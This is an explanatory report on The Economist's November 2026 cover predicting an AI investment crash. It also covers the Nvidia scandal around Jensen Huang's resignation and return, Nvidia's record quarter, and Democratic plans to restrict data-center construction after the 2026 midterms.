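# The Economist's November 2026 cover story predicting an AI crash

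## What did The Economist publish, and when?

In mid-November 2026 The Economist, a London weekly that covers politics, business and finance, ran a cover about a possible crash in artificial intelligence. The cover accompanied a leader, an unsigned editorial that states the magazine's own view. It appeared while shares of Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, were falling steeply, and some investors took it as a reason to buy.

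The issue almost certainly bears the date Saturday 14 November 2026. The magazine dates its issues on Saturdays, as The Economist (2025) did with its issue of 15 November 2025. The fullest summary of the leader, 臺灣郵報's *《經濟學人》示警AI泡沫若破台灣衝擊恐更大* (2026), went online in Taiwan in the small hours of 15 November, when it was still the evening of the 14th in London, and it refers to the latest issue. (The outlet's name means Taiwan Post.)

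Sources word the story differently. *Does the Economist cover indicator still work?* (Kuemmerle, 2026), from a commodities newsletter, gives the cover line as "Whatever next?" and describes a cover about AI money drying up. 臺灣郵報 gives the cover's theme as "Why you should expect an AI crash". The first is probably the cover line and the second the headline of the leader inside, since the magazine often words the two differently. This is an inference, because neither outlet mentions the other's wording.

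The headline also circulates as "Why you should expect AI to crash", which is a little misleading because it could suggest that the software will stop working. 臺灣郵報 describes a crash in investment and share prices.

It is less clear what the leader blames for the crash than headlines about it suggest. 三立新聞網, a Taiwanese broadcaster's site, reported in *《經濟學人》淪最強反指標？* (2026) that the cover predicted an AI crash and hinted at a crisis at Nvidia. There is less evidence that the leader also cites Democrats' plans to target data centers. 臺灣郵報 mentions a one-day plunge in the Nasdaq, an American share index heavy in technology companies, after worries grew about the regulation of data centers, but it does not attribute that point to The Economist.

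### The AI trade, and what a crash in it would be

The AI trade is investors' collective bet on the companies they expect to gain from AI. These include AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which train models and sell access to them. The labs rent computing power from hyperscalers, which are very large cloud companies that build their own data centers (such as Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet), and from neoclouds, which are smaller, usually indebted companies that rent out AI chips (such as CoreWeave). Hyperscalers and neoclouds in turn buy chips, mainly from Nvidia. Their spending on data centers and chips is capital expenditure, which means spending on long-lived assets.

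One company's capital expenditure is therefore another's revenue. Dario Perkins, a strategist at the research firm TS Lombard, emphasized this in an October 2026 note, which 董 summarized for Chinese readers in *AI崩盘终极推演*. As long as the hyperscalers keep spending, sales inside the group keep rising, even if households and ordinary businesses pay no more for AI than before. Perkins judges whether the boom can last by the share of revenue that comes from those outside customers, which he found had barely improved.

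In circular financing, a supplier invests in or lends to a customer, which then spends the money on the supplier's products. The purchases are real, but they are weak evidence of independent demand. Takshashila Institution's *The AI Investment Cycle* (2026) gives the standard example. In September 2025, Nvidia committed to investing up to $100 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI committed to buying millions of Nvidia's chips.

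A bubble is a period when asset prices are well above what the assets' future profits can justify. A bear market is, by convention, a fall of 20% or more from a recent high. A crash here means a fast, large fall in the prices of AI-related shares and debt.

None of these terms describes the technology. Share prices depend on expected profits, and AI can work well while the companies building it earn less than investors expected. Competition may force prices down, or revenue may arrive years after the spending. Many AI optimists accept this. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* (2025) lists Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Sundar Pichai of Google and Sam Altman of OpenAI among the executives who have acknowledged an AI bubble. The investor Ruchir Sharma took a similar position in Foreign Affairs in October 2026. In the Chinese version, 虎嗅网's *谁会刺破AI泡沫？* (2026), Sharma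 calls the technology real and expects a brutal shakeout among roughly 70,000 AI start-ups, after which a few survivors would continue the work.

*If you thought the global financial crisis was bad*, a guest essay in The Economist by the short-seller Carson Block, argues that AI's success would cause the crash. The essay gives Block's view, not the magazine's. In Block's account, AI displaces many highly paid workers within a few years. They stop paying into their retirement accounts and start withdrawing from them, and the money comes largely out of the passive funds that hold shares in big companies. In the November leader, by contrast, the trouble is that AI earns too little.

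### The leader's argument

臺灣郵報 mixes its summary of the leader with its own analysis, including a long passage on Taiwan's exports, so some of its claims may not come from The Economist. It attributes three claims to The Economist by name.

- A large correction in the AI investment boom, or even a crash, is becoming more likely.
- For the data centers now planned to earn a return that ordinary investors would accept, the AI industry may need annual revenue of several trillion dollars by around 2030.
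- If the bubble bursts, the result would probably look more like the dotcom bust of 2000 than the financial crisis of 2008. Technology shares would plunge, some companies would fail, and investment and consumption would weaken, perhaps enough for a mild recession. The financial system as a whole would keep working.

The argument depends mostly on the revenue estimate, which is not unusual. Perkins cites studies that put the requirement at $2.5 trillion to $3 trillion a year by 2030. The estimate gives the revenue that would justify the spending, so a reader could accept it and still believe that the revenue will come. The conclusion "expect a crash" also requires a reason to think that the revenue will fall short or arrive late.

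臺灣郵報 gives such a reason but doesn't make clear whose it is. America's lead over China in AI models has shrunk, by some estimates to months. If a rival can catch up in half a year and charge less, or nothing, OpenAI and Anthropic will struggle to keep their prices high. The summary treats Anthropic's planned stock-market listing as a test of this, because buyers of the shares will have to judge whether a model company can keep its advantage.

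The summary's account of how the damage would spread is equally hard to attribute. The ten largest companies in the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, make up nearly 40% of its value, so people who buy the index to spread their money across 500 businesses still depend heavily on a few technology firms. Shares also account for close to 40% of American households' net worth. A big enough fall in share prices would make households feel poorer and spend less, even if no bank failed.

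The case against a repeat of 2008 rests on who holds the debt. In 2008 falling house prices caused mortgage losses that spread to heavily indebted banks, until credit froze. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta have strong profits and have paid for much of their building with their own cash and equity. The borrowers at risk are neoclouds, data-center developers and start-ups that must keep raising money to grow. In October Perkins similarly argued that the technology giants would survive on their balance sheets, while neoclouds and independent model developers would face a wave of defaults.

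臺灣郵報 adds that the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, has room to cut interest rates, whereas in 1873, the year of a railway-finance panic, the country had no modern central bank. The comparison probably comes from the leader, because the summary mentions 1873 without introducing it. 臺灣郵報 also says that high inflation could stop the Fed from cutting quickly, but this reads more like the Taiwanese outlet's own correction of The Economist, since it is presented as a "more precise" way of putting things.

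This forecast is loose. The summary gives no date, probability or size for the crash, and the year 2030 belongs to the revenue estimate. "Expect" in the headline normally means that something is more likely than not, which is stronger than the "becoming more likely" that 臺灣郵報 reports from the text. Perkins, by contrast, predicted that the boom would end in early 2028, with the S&P 500 down 30% and technology shares down 40%. That forecast may well be wrong, but it is specific enough for readers to check.

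It is also hard to work out what the leader predicted, because chipmakers' shares had already crashed in the ordinary sense. 钛媒体's *全球芯片股较峰值回撤近四成，AI泡沫破了吗？* reports that by 15 November chip shares worldwide stood nearly 40% below their peak, while sectors unconnected with AI had reached new highs. It was still unclear whether prices would fall further and whether the damage would reach the hyperscalers, the credit markets and the wider economy.

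Economist leaders often end with advice to governments or investors, but 臺灣郵報 reports none from this one. 臺灣郵報 itself urges Taiwan to watch whether the big American technology companies cut their capital expenditure, and to worry less about whether Nvidia's shares fall by 20% or 30%.

### What the magazine had said before

The Economist had been worrying about an AI bust for more than a year. In September 2025 it published an article on what would happen if the boom went wrong, which the Australian site The Nightly republished as *What if the AI investment boom faces a chill that shocks markets*. The introduction warned of "brutal financial pain". America's large technology firms were then on course to spend nearly $400 billion that year on AI infrastructure, and analysts expected worldwide spending on data centers to pass $3 trillion by the end of 2028. By October 2026 Perkins put the American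 companies' spending at about $1 trillion a year, more than double the 2025 figure.

Another Economist article, *What if the AI bubble bursts*, set out what makes some crashes worse than others. One factor is whether the spending leaves anything useful behind. Much of what Japanese electronics firms built in the 1980s proved useless, whereas England's railway mania left a rail network, and the surplus fiber-optic cable of the late 1990s now carries streaming and video calls. Another factor is who takes the losses. The economic harm is limited when many investors each lose a little, as they did after the dotcom boom. The November 2026 leader's preference for 2000 over 2008 as a guide follows from that second factor.

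The Economist's issue of 15 November 2025, published almost exactly a year before the crash cover, carried a piece titled "How markets could topple the global economy". That sounds more frightening than the mild recession in 臺灣郵報's summary of the 2026 leader. The magazine seems to have become surer that a crash was coming but no gloomier about its consequences.

The Economist ran several related covers in the autumn of 2026. In early September it pictured Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, as "The sorcerer of silicon". About two weeks later it ran a cover on whether anyone could stop the AI arms race, which Mark (2026) shared with readers of an investment blog in *Economist cover*. The 10 October cover read "Will bonds blow up?", and the magazine also wrote about AI companies' debts that month.

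Kuemmerle, who trades against magazine covers, counts the Huang cover as bullish and the November one as bearish, which would mean the magazine reversed itself in about ten weeks. This may be a fair description of its covers, but it seems too harsh on its judgment. A flattering title for a chief executive is not a forecast of the share price, and the articles had raised the possibility of a crash since 2025. By November 2026 their wording had changed from "what if" to "expect".

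### From the midterms to the cover

The leader came at the end of eleven unusually bad days for the AI trade.

- 3 November: Americans vote in the midterm elections. An Economist article in the listings of The Nightly describes Democrats as set to control both chambers of Congress, and some in the party want to target data centers.
- 8 November: Nvidia's board opens an independent investigation into Huang's personal relationship with a former executive, possible conflicts of interest, and whether some shipments broke export controls, the US rules on which chips may go to which countries. The date comes from a later company filing, which 蔡 (2026), in *AI狂潮裂縫*, describes.
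- 10 November: With technology shares falling, Labia (2026), in *Is the AI bubble finally bursting?*, writes that investors are questioning the boom and its dependence on borrowed money.
- 13 November: Huang has resigned by this date, a Friday, when the journalist Derek Thompson publishes a set of questions and answers about the resignation. (Huang was back by 28 November, according to Folha de S.Paulo's *IA acaba com era do software barato* (2026).)
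- 14 November: The probable date of the crash issue.

Estimates of how far Nvidia had fallen by then depend on the starting point. Kuemmerle puts the fall at 29% from the Huang cover in September to the week of the new issue, including a 20% drop in the last two weeks. Thompson (2026), in *Did Jensen Huang Just Pop the AI Bubble?*, puts it at nearly 40% from October to 17 November. Both figures can be right if the shares kept rising for a while after the September cover.

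The Economist normally goes to press on a Thursday, which that week was 12 November. Its editors would have known about the election result and the trouble at Nvidia, but they may have finished the leader before Huang resigned.

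## What happened at Nvidia, and why did it shake the whole sector?

Jensen Huang resigned on Thursday 12 November, probably the same day that the crash issue went to press. Press reports had linked him to a woman who American officials believed was working for Chinese intelligence. Her former company may have passed Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia's shares fell about 30% between their October peak and the weekend of the cover. Some of that fall came before the scandal, and other chipmakers' shares fell about as far, so the scandal explains only part of the sector's fall.

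### From the first report to Huang's return

The New York Times broke the story on 29 October that American officials were examining whether an executive at a Singapore data-center company was steering advanced Nvidia chips to China. The officials concluded that she was a Chinese intelligence asset, and surveillance showed that she had become close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Political Wire's *Nvidia Chief Is Seen as Target of Chinese Spy Plot* (2026) quotes the main passage. President Trump reportedly chose to do nothing in response (Shanklin, *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang may have been the target*, 2026).

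The executive, Alice Huang, is a Chinese citizen and is not related to Jensen Huang. She helped found the company, Megaspeed, and ran it for some months in 2023. In *Nvidia*, the British columnist Dunt (2026) describes Megaspeed as Nvidia's main business partner in Southeast Asia. *The Nvidia 'spy' was real, but China export controls are realer* (Tatlow, 2026) cites company records in which Megaspeed's assets rose from $32.9 million in 2023 to $2.98 billion in 2024. Singapore's authorities began investigating the company in 2025 over alleged financial improprieties.

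Nvidia's board opened its investigation on Sunday 8 November, declaring its confidence in Huang and citing only the reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him. In *A Message to Our Company*, sent to staff the same day, Huang admitted that he had been unfaithful to his wife and promised to cooperate. Two days later the independent directors hired Joon Kim, a former acting US attorney in New York, and the law firm Wachtell Lipton to investigate.

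The board's support lasted four days. That week the New York Times reported a second relationship, this time with an Nvidia executive (Tangermann, 2026, *“Diva Down:” Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns*). This raised a more ordinary corporate problem, because a chief executive has power over his employees' careers. On 12 November Nvidia announced that Huang had resigned as president, chief executive and director, effective immediately. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer since 2013, became interim chief executive, and Harvey Jones became the first person to chair the board.

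The announcement came before the New York market opened at 2:30pm London time. By then The Economist's editors had probably written most of the leader, though they could still change it. The timing isn't very important, because the scandal was already two weeks old and the argument 臺灣郵報 reports is about AI revenue, which doesn't depend on who runs Nvidia.

On 23 November, Nvidia announced that its board had voted unanimously to reinstate Huang after a short absence. The directors said they were satisfied with his candor and, after hearing from senior levels of the US government, were confident that his return posed no national security risk. Jones stayed on as chair and the investigation continued. Oneindia's *Nvidia Board Joins Jensen Huang Under Scrutiny After Reinstating Embattled CEO* (2026) reported that the decision brought the directors under scrutiny too.

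Commentators often run together what Huang has admitted and what officials or reporters allege. The main claims stood as follows in late November.

| Claim | Status | Basis and response |
|---|---|---|
| Alice Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset | Alleged | The New York Times attributes this conclusion to American officials |
| Jensen Huang had a relationship with her | Reported, unconfirmed | Huang admitted an affair but named no one |
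| Megaspeed diverted Nvidia chips to China | Alleged | Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it will cooperate with US investigators |
| The affair compromised Nvidia's secrets or national security | Unproven | Nvidia's board had "no reason to believe" so when it opened its investigation |

### How the scandal could cost Nvidia money

Stricter export controls are the most direct threat. In 2025 Trump's Commerce Department relaxed controls the Biden administration had imposed, after Huang and other Nvidia executives lobbied for the change. Tatlow reports that this angered many people, including some in the national security establishment. The scandal strengthened their case just as Democrats won both houses of Congress. On the day Huang resigned, John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the congressional committee on China, called for bipartisan export-control legislation in the year-end defense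 bill. Congress passes a defense bill every year, so a measure attached to it has better odds than one that must pass alone.

The amount of revenue that such a law would put at risk is disputed. *The Economy Is Low Key Crashing Right Now* (Tangermann, 2026) cites estimates that as much as 20% of Nvidia's revenue came from demand linked to China. *Nvidia is Melting Down and Other News*, by the economist Baker (2026), gives the same figure. It also links to an article about a short seller (an investor who profits when a share price falls) who put China's share of Nvidia's compute sales at over 20%, while Nvidia put it at under 1%.

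In the latest quarter, 20% of revenue would be about $23 billion and 1% about $1.2 billion. The two sides may be counting different things. Nvidia would probably not record a chip sold to a company in Singapore as a Chinese sale, even if the buyer sent it on to China or rented it to a Chinese customer. Nvidia's figure could therefore be accurate and still understate its dependence on Chinese demand.

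The 20% estimate still looks high. Megaspeed's total assets at the end of 2024 were about an eighth of what 20% would imply for a single quarter, so reaching that share would take many more buyers like it, or much larger ones. The estimate may also include Chinese companies that lawfully rent chips in data centers abroad. The short seller has a financial interest in a high estimate, though that doesn't make it wrong.

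Tatlow argues that losing Chinese demand would hurt Nvidia less because it can sell the same chips elsewhere. China was itself becoming a less dependable market. Hundreds of thousands of chips were sitting in Hong Kong, unable to enter the mainland, and Beijing wants to rely less on foreign suppliers. Baker thinks the loss would matter more than its size suggests, because Chinese buyers presumably paid full price while Nvidia was helping to finance many of its other customers. Who is right depends on whether chips stay scarce. While buyers are queuing, Nvidia can replace a Chinese order within weeks. If the hyperscalers cut their capital expenditure, Nvidia would lose hyperscaler and Chinese demand at the same time.

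Legal liability is harder to estimate because much depends on what Nvidia's managers knew about where Megaspeed's chips were going, and investigators had published no findings by the time Huang returned. Nvidia has acknowledged "ongoing government investigations and inquiries" without listing them. AiSeek's *NVIDIA posts record $115.8 billion in revenue* (2026) mentions an accounting investigation by the Securities and Exchange Commission, America's markets regulator. Such an investigation would be serious, but AiSeek is a weak source, and the same page misprints Nvidia's quarterly revenue as $1,158 billion.

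On 17 November Nvidia set up a board committee on national security and export controls, and its trade compliance staff now report to that committee. It later began looking for a chief compliance officer. These steps should lower the chance of future violations, but they don't protect Nvidia from penalties for past ones, and closer checks on buyers could reduce its sales.

For a few days, losing Huang looked like the largest risk. Dunt writes that about 60 people reported directly to Huang, and quotes an investor who had no idea who the next most capable person at the company was. Huang's return reduced the risk, but the investigators could still find something that forces him out again.

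### How far the shares fell, and when

Before the market opened on Monday 16 November, Baker put the fall at 30% from the October peak, or close to $2 trillion. This helps to reconcile Kuemmerle's 29% with Thompson's nearly 40%.

Baker's figure fits the cover best, since the last trading day before his article was Friday 13 November. It is also consistent with Kuemmerle's if the October peak was only slightly above the early September price. Thompson's number also starts from October and appeared a day after Baker's, so both can be right only if the shares fell roughly another tenth on the Monday, or if "nearly 40" is a generous rounding. These are commentators' figures, not closing prices, so "about 30% from the peak by 13 November" is a good estimate but not an exact figure.

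How much of the fall the scandal could have caused can be roughly estimated from Kuemmerle's numbers. The 20% drop he gives for the last two weeks began at about the time of the New York Times report. To be down 29% overall, the shares must already have been about 11% below their September level before then. Roughly a third of the decline therefore came before the public knew anything about Alice Huang.

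There was other bad news in the same two weeks as the scandal. Labia describes a heavy fall in technology shares in the week of the midterms, the third significant one in recent weeks, followed by a moderate recovery. The best evidence of the scandal's own effect comes from the morning of 12 November, when Tangermann reported Nvidia's shares down more than 11% before the market opened. On Baker's figures, that would be somewhat more than $500 billion, close to Dunt's figure for the cost of the affair. Early trading can exaggerate a move, but investors clearly thought the resignation made Nvidia worth much less.

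### Why the trouble spread

Thompson notes that the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks the chip industry, fell about as far as Nvidia did, so something must have worried investors about chipmakers as a group. If the problems had been Nvidia's alone, its competitors should have gained, because customers who no longer trusted Nvidia could have bought from them instead.

The trouble at Nvidia shook the whole sector partly because a stricter export-control law would bind every American chipmaker. Nvidia also financed other companies in the sector. Baker lists its equity stakes in neoclouds and AI companies, its loans to customers, and its guarantees on loans they took out to buy its chips. A new chief executive under close scrutiny might have stopped such deals. Some customers would then have had to borrow on worse terms or buy fewer chips, and lenders who had relied on a guarantee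 from the industry's richest company would have reassessed borrowers they knew less well. Baker expected a large hit to the neoclouds and AI companies that depended on this support.

Nvidia's suppliers are exposed as well. Nvidia's supply commitments, which are its promises to buy parts and manufacturing capacity, rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's official filing. The new total is more than three times Nvidia's quarterly revenue. If demand for AI chips fell, either Nvidia would have to pay for capacity it didn't need or its suppliers would have to accept smaller orders.

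Index funds spread the losses to people who never chose to bet on AI. Such a fund holds each company in proportion to its market value. If a company makes up 8% of an index, a 30% fall in its shares cuts the fund's value by 2.4%. The fund doesn't need to sell at that point, because the company's weight shrinks along with its price, but it will have to sell later if frightened savers withdraw their money. In National Memo's *The AI Bubble Is Now Deflating Fast* (2026), Baker expects large losses for retirement savers and pension funds, and possible trouble for people with annuities from insurance companies. He still thinks it is better for the bubble to deflate now than to burst later, because a bubble misdirects investment.

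The scandal may also have led investors to reconsider beliefs they already doubted. Many knew that Nvidia was financing its customers, but Baker writes that the arrangements went much further than most people had imagined. This would explain why a story about one man's conduct moved the shares of companies he didn't run. The explanation is hard to test, because shares would have fallen in the same way if investors were simply growing more nervous about AI that autumn.

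### The November results

Five days after the resignation, Nvidia reported the best quarter in its history. Revenue was $115.8 billion, up 103% from a year earlier and 20% from the previous quarter, and net income was $65.3 billion. Data centers supplied about 93% of the revenue, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). These figures make it unlikely that demand for AI chips had already collapsed.

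But the quarter ended on 25 October, four days before the New York Times published its report, so the results can't show whether the scandal reduced Nvidia's sales. The company's forecast for the next quarter is more useful. Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion, and *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn* (Wraight, 2026) confirms that this excludes China. On its face, the forecast suggests that Nvidia can keep growing without Chinese customers. It doesn't settle the argument over the 20% estimate, though, because it could still include sales to companies outside China that serve Chinese users.

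The forecast is also weaker than it looks, because the coming quarter contains an extra week, as secwatch.observer points out. Revenue of $130 billion over 14 weeks is about $9.3 billion a week, up about 4% from $8.9 billion in the quarter just finished. Growth the quarter before was 20%. Nvidia's forecast allows for revenue 3% higher or lower, so weekly growth could be anywhere from about 1% to 7%. The company also expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making its products, to fall from about 75% to between 71% and 72%. These are still extraordinary numbers for a company of this size, but growth is slowing.

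Nvidia's mix of customers also changed. Hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of data-center products. The other $47.5 billion went to a group made up of AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses, whose purchases nearly tripled in a year. Those totals imply that sales to hyperscalers grew by roughly 70%, and that the other group supplied more than half of the year's growth. Nvidia doesn't disclose how much of that growth came from neoclouds. If the share is large, Nvidia's growth now depends more on customers who borrow heavily, some of them with Nvidia's help.

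### Does too much depend on one company?

Dunt thinks the episode exposed a badly built economy. In his account, Nvidia relied so heavily on one man that his affairs could wreck it, and the damage spread because the AI sector relied so heavily on Nvidia. The world economy, he argues, was so dependent on the sector that everyone was at risk. He blames a habit, common among technology companies since Steve Jobs ran Apple, of treating the chief executive as a monarch, which means one person's mistake can destabilize the whole business.

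The part about Huang is the least convincing. A chipmaker's products take years to design, and Nvidia's customers had placed many of their orders long before he left. Baker objects more sharply that anyone who thinks the AI boom needs Jensen Huang must also think it is a bubble. If customers want the chips because AI earns them money, they will buy from his successor, but if they bought because Huang arranged the financing, much of the demand was never independent. Jacobides (2026), in *Jensen Huang is back, but his departure exposed something*, also argues that the boom doesn't depend on who runs Nvidia, and that what matters is who keeps the gains from AI.

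Dunt's argument about the company is stronger. Nvidia sold $107.6 billion of data-center products in three months, and no rival could replace that quickly if export penalties or a financial scandal interrupted its business. The sector's dependence on Nvidia would be dangerous even with a blameless chief executive. Eleven days under Kress were far too short to test that danger, and nothing interrupted the supply of chips during them.

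Thompson asked on 17 November whether Huang had just popped the AI bubble, and answered "No!" The results Nvidia released later that day partly support him, because its customers were still buying at a record rate. They are weaker evidence that there was no bubble, because Nvidia's revenue comes from its customers' spending and would look excellent until the quarter when those customers decided they had bought too much.

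## What could Democrats do to data centers?

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026 and take control in January 2027, but they can't stop data-center construction nationwide if President Trump vetoes the bill. States and towns can restrict construction without his agreement. Texas, Ohio and Georgia, which have much of the planned capacity, elected Democratic governors who had promised to pause or slow building. The most likely result is delays and higher costs in some states, which would hurt companies that build with borrowed money far more than they would hurt Amazon or Microsoft.

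### What Democrats proposed

In Congress, the most drastic proposal is the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act. Its sponsors are Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York. It would halt construction of new AI data centers until Congress passes a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI. (Bills on the safety of advanced models are a different matter, although passing one might meet that condition.)

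The bill has some well-placed supporters. *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (Times Republican, 2026) reports that Jim McGovern of Massachusetts, Chellie Pingree of Maine and two members-elect called for a moratorium at a press conference on 17 November. McGovern is the top Democrat on the committee that decides which bills reach the House floor. *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on the House energy committee, has also backed a moratorium.

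But most Democrats haven't joined them. Data Center Watch's *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026) found that 23% of the Democrats elected to Congress and 3% of the Republicans support a ban or moratorium, including those who want only a state or local one. In July, *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026) reported that the House energy committee was not considering a moratorium.

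Bills about electricity costs have much wider support. The House voted overwhelmingly to make state regulators consider charging data centers for the cost of their power, as News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026) reported in September. Senate Democrats blocked this bill, the Ratepayer Protection Act, after their leader, Chuck Schumer, called it "toothless". Edwards lists two stronger bills that Democrats backed instead:

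- The GRID Savings Act would make data centers that need at least 150 megawatts pay the grid costs they cause.
- The GRID Act would keep new data centers that need at least 20 megawatts off the public grid, so they would have to supply their own power. Its sponsors are Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat.

Hawley also wants a moratorium. In the week after the election, he urged fellow Republicans to pass one before they lost their Senate majority, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026).

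The campaign promises that matter most to builders came from candidates for governor. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa pledged an "immediate moratorium" until the state legislature passes protections for residents. *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026) lists some of her demands, including union labor and an end to non-disclosure agreements. Data Center Watch counts 12 newly elected governors who support a ban or moratorium, including Kelly Ayotte of New Hampshire, a Republican.

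Towns and counties went further than either. Voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers and went against the industry in all but one (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Ohio had 21 of the measures. Piqua, Urbana and three other communities there banned data centers outright, while Defiance, Sunbury and two others banned those above 25 megawatts. That limit rules out any large AI site. For example, the one SpaceX plans at Bastrop, Texas, would need 700 to 800 megawatts. Some of the Illinois measures were only advisory, so they have no legal force.

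### Did data centers decide the election?

Data centers probably didn't decide the congressional elections at the national level. The best evidence that they did is an SSRS survey in which about 56% of voters called data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The technology analyst Michael Parekh cites the survey from the Wall Street Journal in *The Blue Wave & AI Data Centers* (2026). But voters can call many issues "major", and the result doesn't show which party gained from this one.

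Edwards also mentions a Newsweek analysis that found the lawmakers most in favor of faster data-center construction were the most likely to lose their seats. If most of them were Republicans, as seems likely, many would have lost anyway. Voters were unhappy about the economy and the war in Iran, and Democrats won in places where data centers were not much of an issue.

*AI on the Ballot*, by the technology analyst Ben Thompson (2026), reports that both parties in Wisconsin ran against data centers and accused each other of favoring them. An issue on which both parties agree can't easily decide who wins, but it can shape what the winners do. The industry should probably worry more about that agreement than about the Democrats' majority. In a Bowling Green State University poll, 71% of respondents in Ohio favored a temporary ban on new data centers. Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat there after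 calling the Republican incumbent "the face of data centers".

### Who holds each power

| Lever | Who holds the power | Is Trump's signature needed? | How fast it could slow construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity tariffs | State utility regulators, whom Congress can direct | Only for a federal law | Months or longer, by raising costs |
| Moratoria | Congress, state legislatures and local governments | Only for a national one | Almost at once for new projects |
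| Tax breaks | Mainly state legislatures | Only for federal taxes | After a legislative session |
| Permits | Mainly state agencies, often under a governor's direction | No | Within days |
| Environmental review | Federal agencies under Trump, and states with their own review laws | Only to change federal law | Months for each new project |
| Hearings and subpoenas | Committees of the House and Senate | No | No direct effect |

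Overriding a Trump veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. The technology blogger Friedman (2026), in *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world*, cites a projection of at least 258 Democratic seats in the House and counts at least seven gains in the Senate. Seven gains would give Democrats 54 senators, which is also short of the 60 votes that most Senate bills need, so even a bill that Trump liked would require Republican votes. An electricity bill could get them, but a national moratorium almost certainly couldn't.

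Spending bills give Democrats more leverage, because Trump needs Congress to fund the government. Pingree is in line to chair the House subcommittee that funds the Interior Department, and could try to attach conditions on data centers to the department's budget. Trump could still refuse to sign, but that would cause a partial shutdown.

Higher electricity tariffs alone would rarely stop a project, because an AI data center spends much more on chips than on power. A requirement to pay for new power lines and substations in advance would be harder on small builders, who would have to borrow the money before they had any revenue. State regulators can impose such terms without Congress, but they usually hold long proceedings first.

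Federal environmental review is a weak tool for Democrats while Trump runs the agencies that carry it out. It also applies only when a project needs federal land, money or permits. States can demand more, and Lauren Bridges, a University of Virginia researcher whom Edwards interviewed, suggests assessing a project's effect on water and overseeing its emissions more closely.

Hearings can begin in January. Committee chairs can summon executives and demand contracts that companies have kept secret. These powers wouldn't stop construction, but details of a site's power and water use could help local opponents trying to block it.

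### A pause in Texas, worked through

Texas is the best test of what a governor can do, because it has about a quarter of America's planned AI capacity and has already tried a pause under a Republican. *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* (Mesa, 2026) reports that in August Governor Abbott stopped approvals to power up large new data centers while the state's grid operator audited them. On 21 September he told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing them permits too. Hinojosa, who beat Abbott on 3 November, had called the pause "a scam" that he would drop after the election. The agency was issuing permits again by 16 November.

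A project that was ready for its permit on 21 September therefore lost about eight weeks. *Is CoreWeave's Very Bad Week the Beginning of the End* (Baker, 2026) reports that the yield on the long-term debt of CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, had passed 16% by mid-October. If the project's developer had already borrowed $1 billion at that rate, the delay would cost about $25 million in interest. A company that could borrow at 5% would pay less than $8 million.

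Hinojosa takes office on 19 January, and the Texas legislature's regular session ends on 31 May. If Hinojosa stops permits on the first day in office and the legislature acts on the session's last day, the pause would last 19 weeks. Interest would be about $58 million at 16%, or $18 million at 5%. These figures exclude the rent the developer would have earned, which could easily be larger. If the legislature passed nothing, the pause could last much longer, because Texas holds regular sessions only every other year.

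Ending the state's tax break might cost as much as the delay. In 2015 Abbott signed a law exempting large data centers from state sales tax on eligible purchases for 20 years, but in June 2026 he said the break should end. The state rate is 6.25%, so a developer buying $1 billion of chips would owe another $62.5 million, and more whenever it replaced them. Unlike a delay, the tax would cost a rich company as much as an indebted one.

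None of this would stop a data center that already has permits and a grid connection, and Parekh notes that most of the capacity due in 2027 is already under way. Parekh also cites an AI investor, quoted in the Wall Street Journal, who thinks 25% to 35% of next year's construction could be at risk. That looks high for a pause that hasn't begun, especially as Hinojosa has softened since winning. Hinojosa told CNN that the objection was to how data centers had taken advantage of Texas, not to data centers themselves. Projects planned for 2028 and later are much more at risk.

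### Share prices in election week

AI stocks were already struggling before the election. On Monday 2 November the Nasdaq-100 closed in a correction, at least 10% below a recent high. But on election day CoreWeave rose 7.2% and the software and cloud company Oracle rose 5.9%, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Climbs 7.16% as Nasdaq and S&P 500 Finish Higher* (2026).

On Wednesday, after Democrats won Congress, shares in big tech companies rose while those in data-center operators fell. The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends higher after Democrats win Congress; data centre stocks tumble* (2026) reports that Microsoft closed up 6.7%, Amazon 6.1% and Alphabet 3.2%, while the data-center operators Hut 8 and IREN fell 23% and 11%. Chipmakers fell too, but the S&P 500 gained 1.6%.

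On Thursday the Nasdaq-100 fell 6.4%, its steepest drop since March 2020, and the main chip index fell 12.3%. The seven largest technology companies together lost $1 trillion, according to MercoPress' *Big Tech loses a trillion dollars in a day* (2026). CBS News' *Stocks crater as investors recoil from tech companies amid AI risks* (2026) attributed the fall to fears that the new Congress would slow construction. This can't be the whole explanation, because investors had known the election result for a day and had bought shares in response. Parekh describes how falling prices forced funds that had bet on chips with borrowed money to sell, which pushed prices down further. One such fund lost 39% in a day.

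Share prices recovered a little on Friday. *The Beginning of the End for the AI Bubble?* (Baker, 2026) reports that over the whole week, CoreWeave fell 15.4%, Oracle 11.2% and the memory-chip maker Micron 22%, while Amazon rose 7.9% and Microsoft 1.7%.

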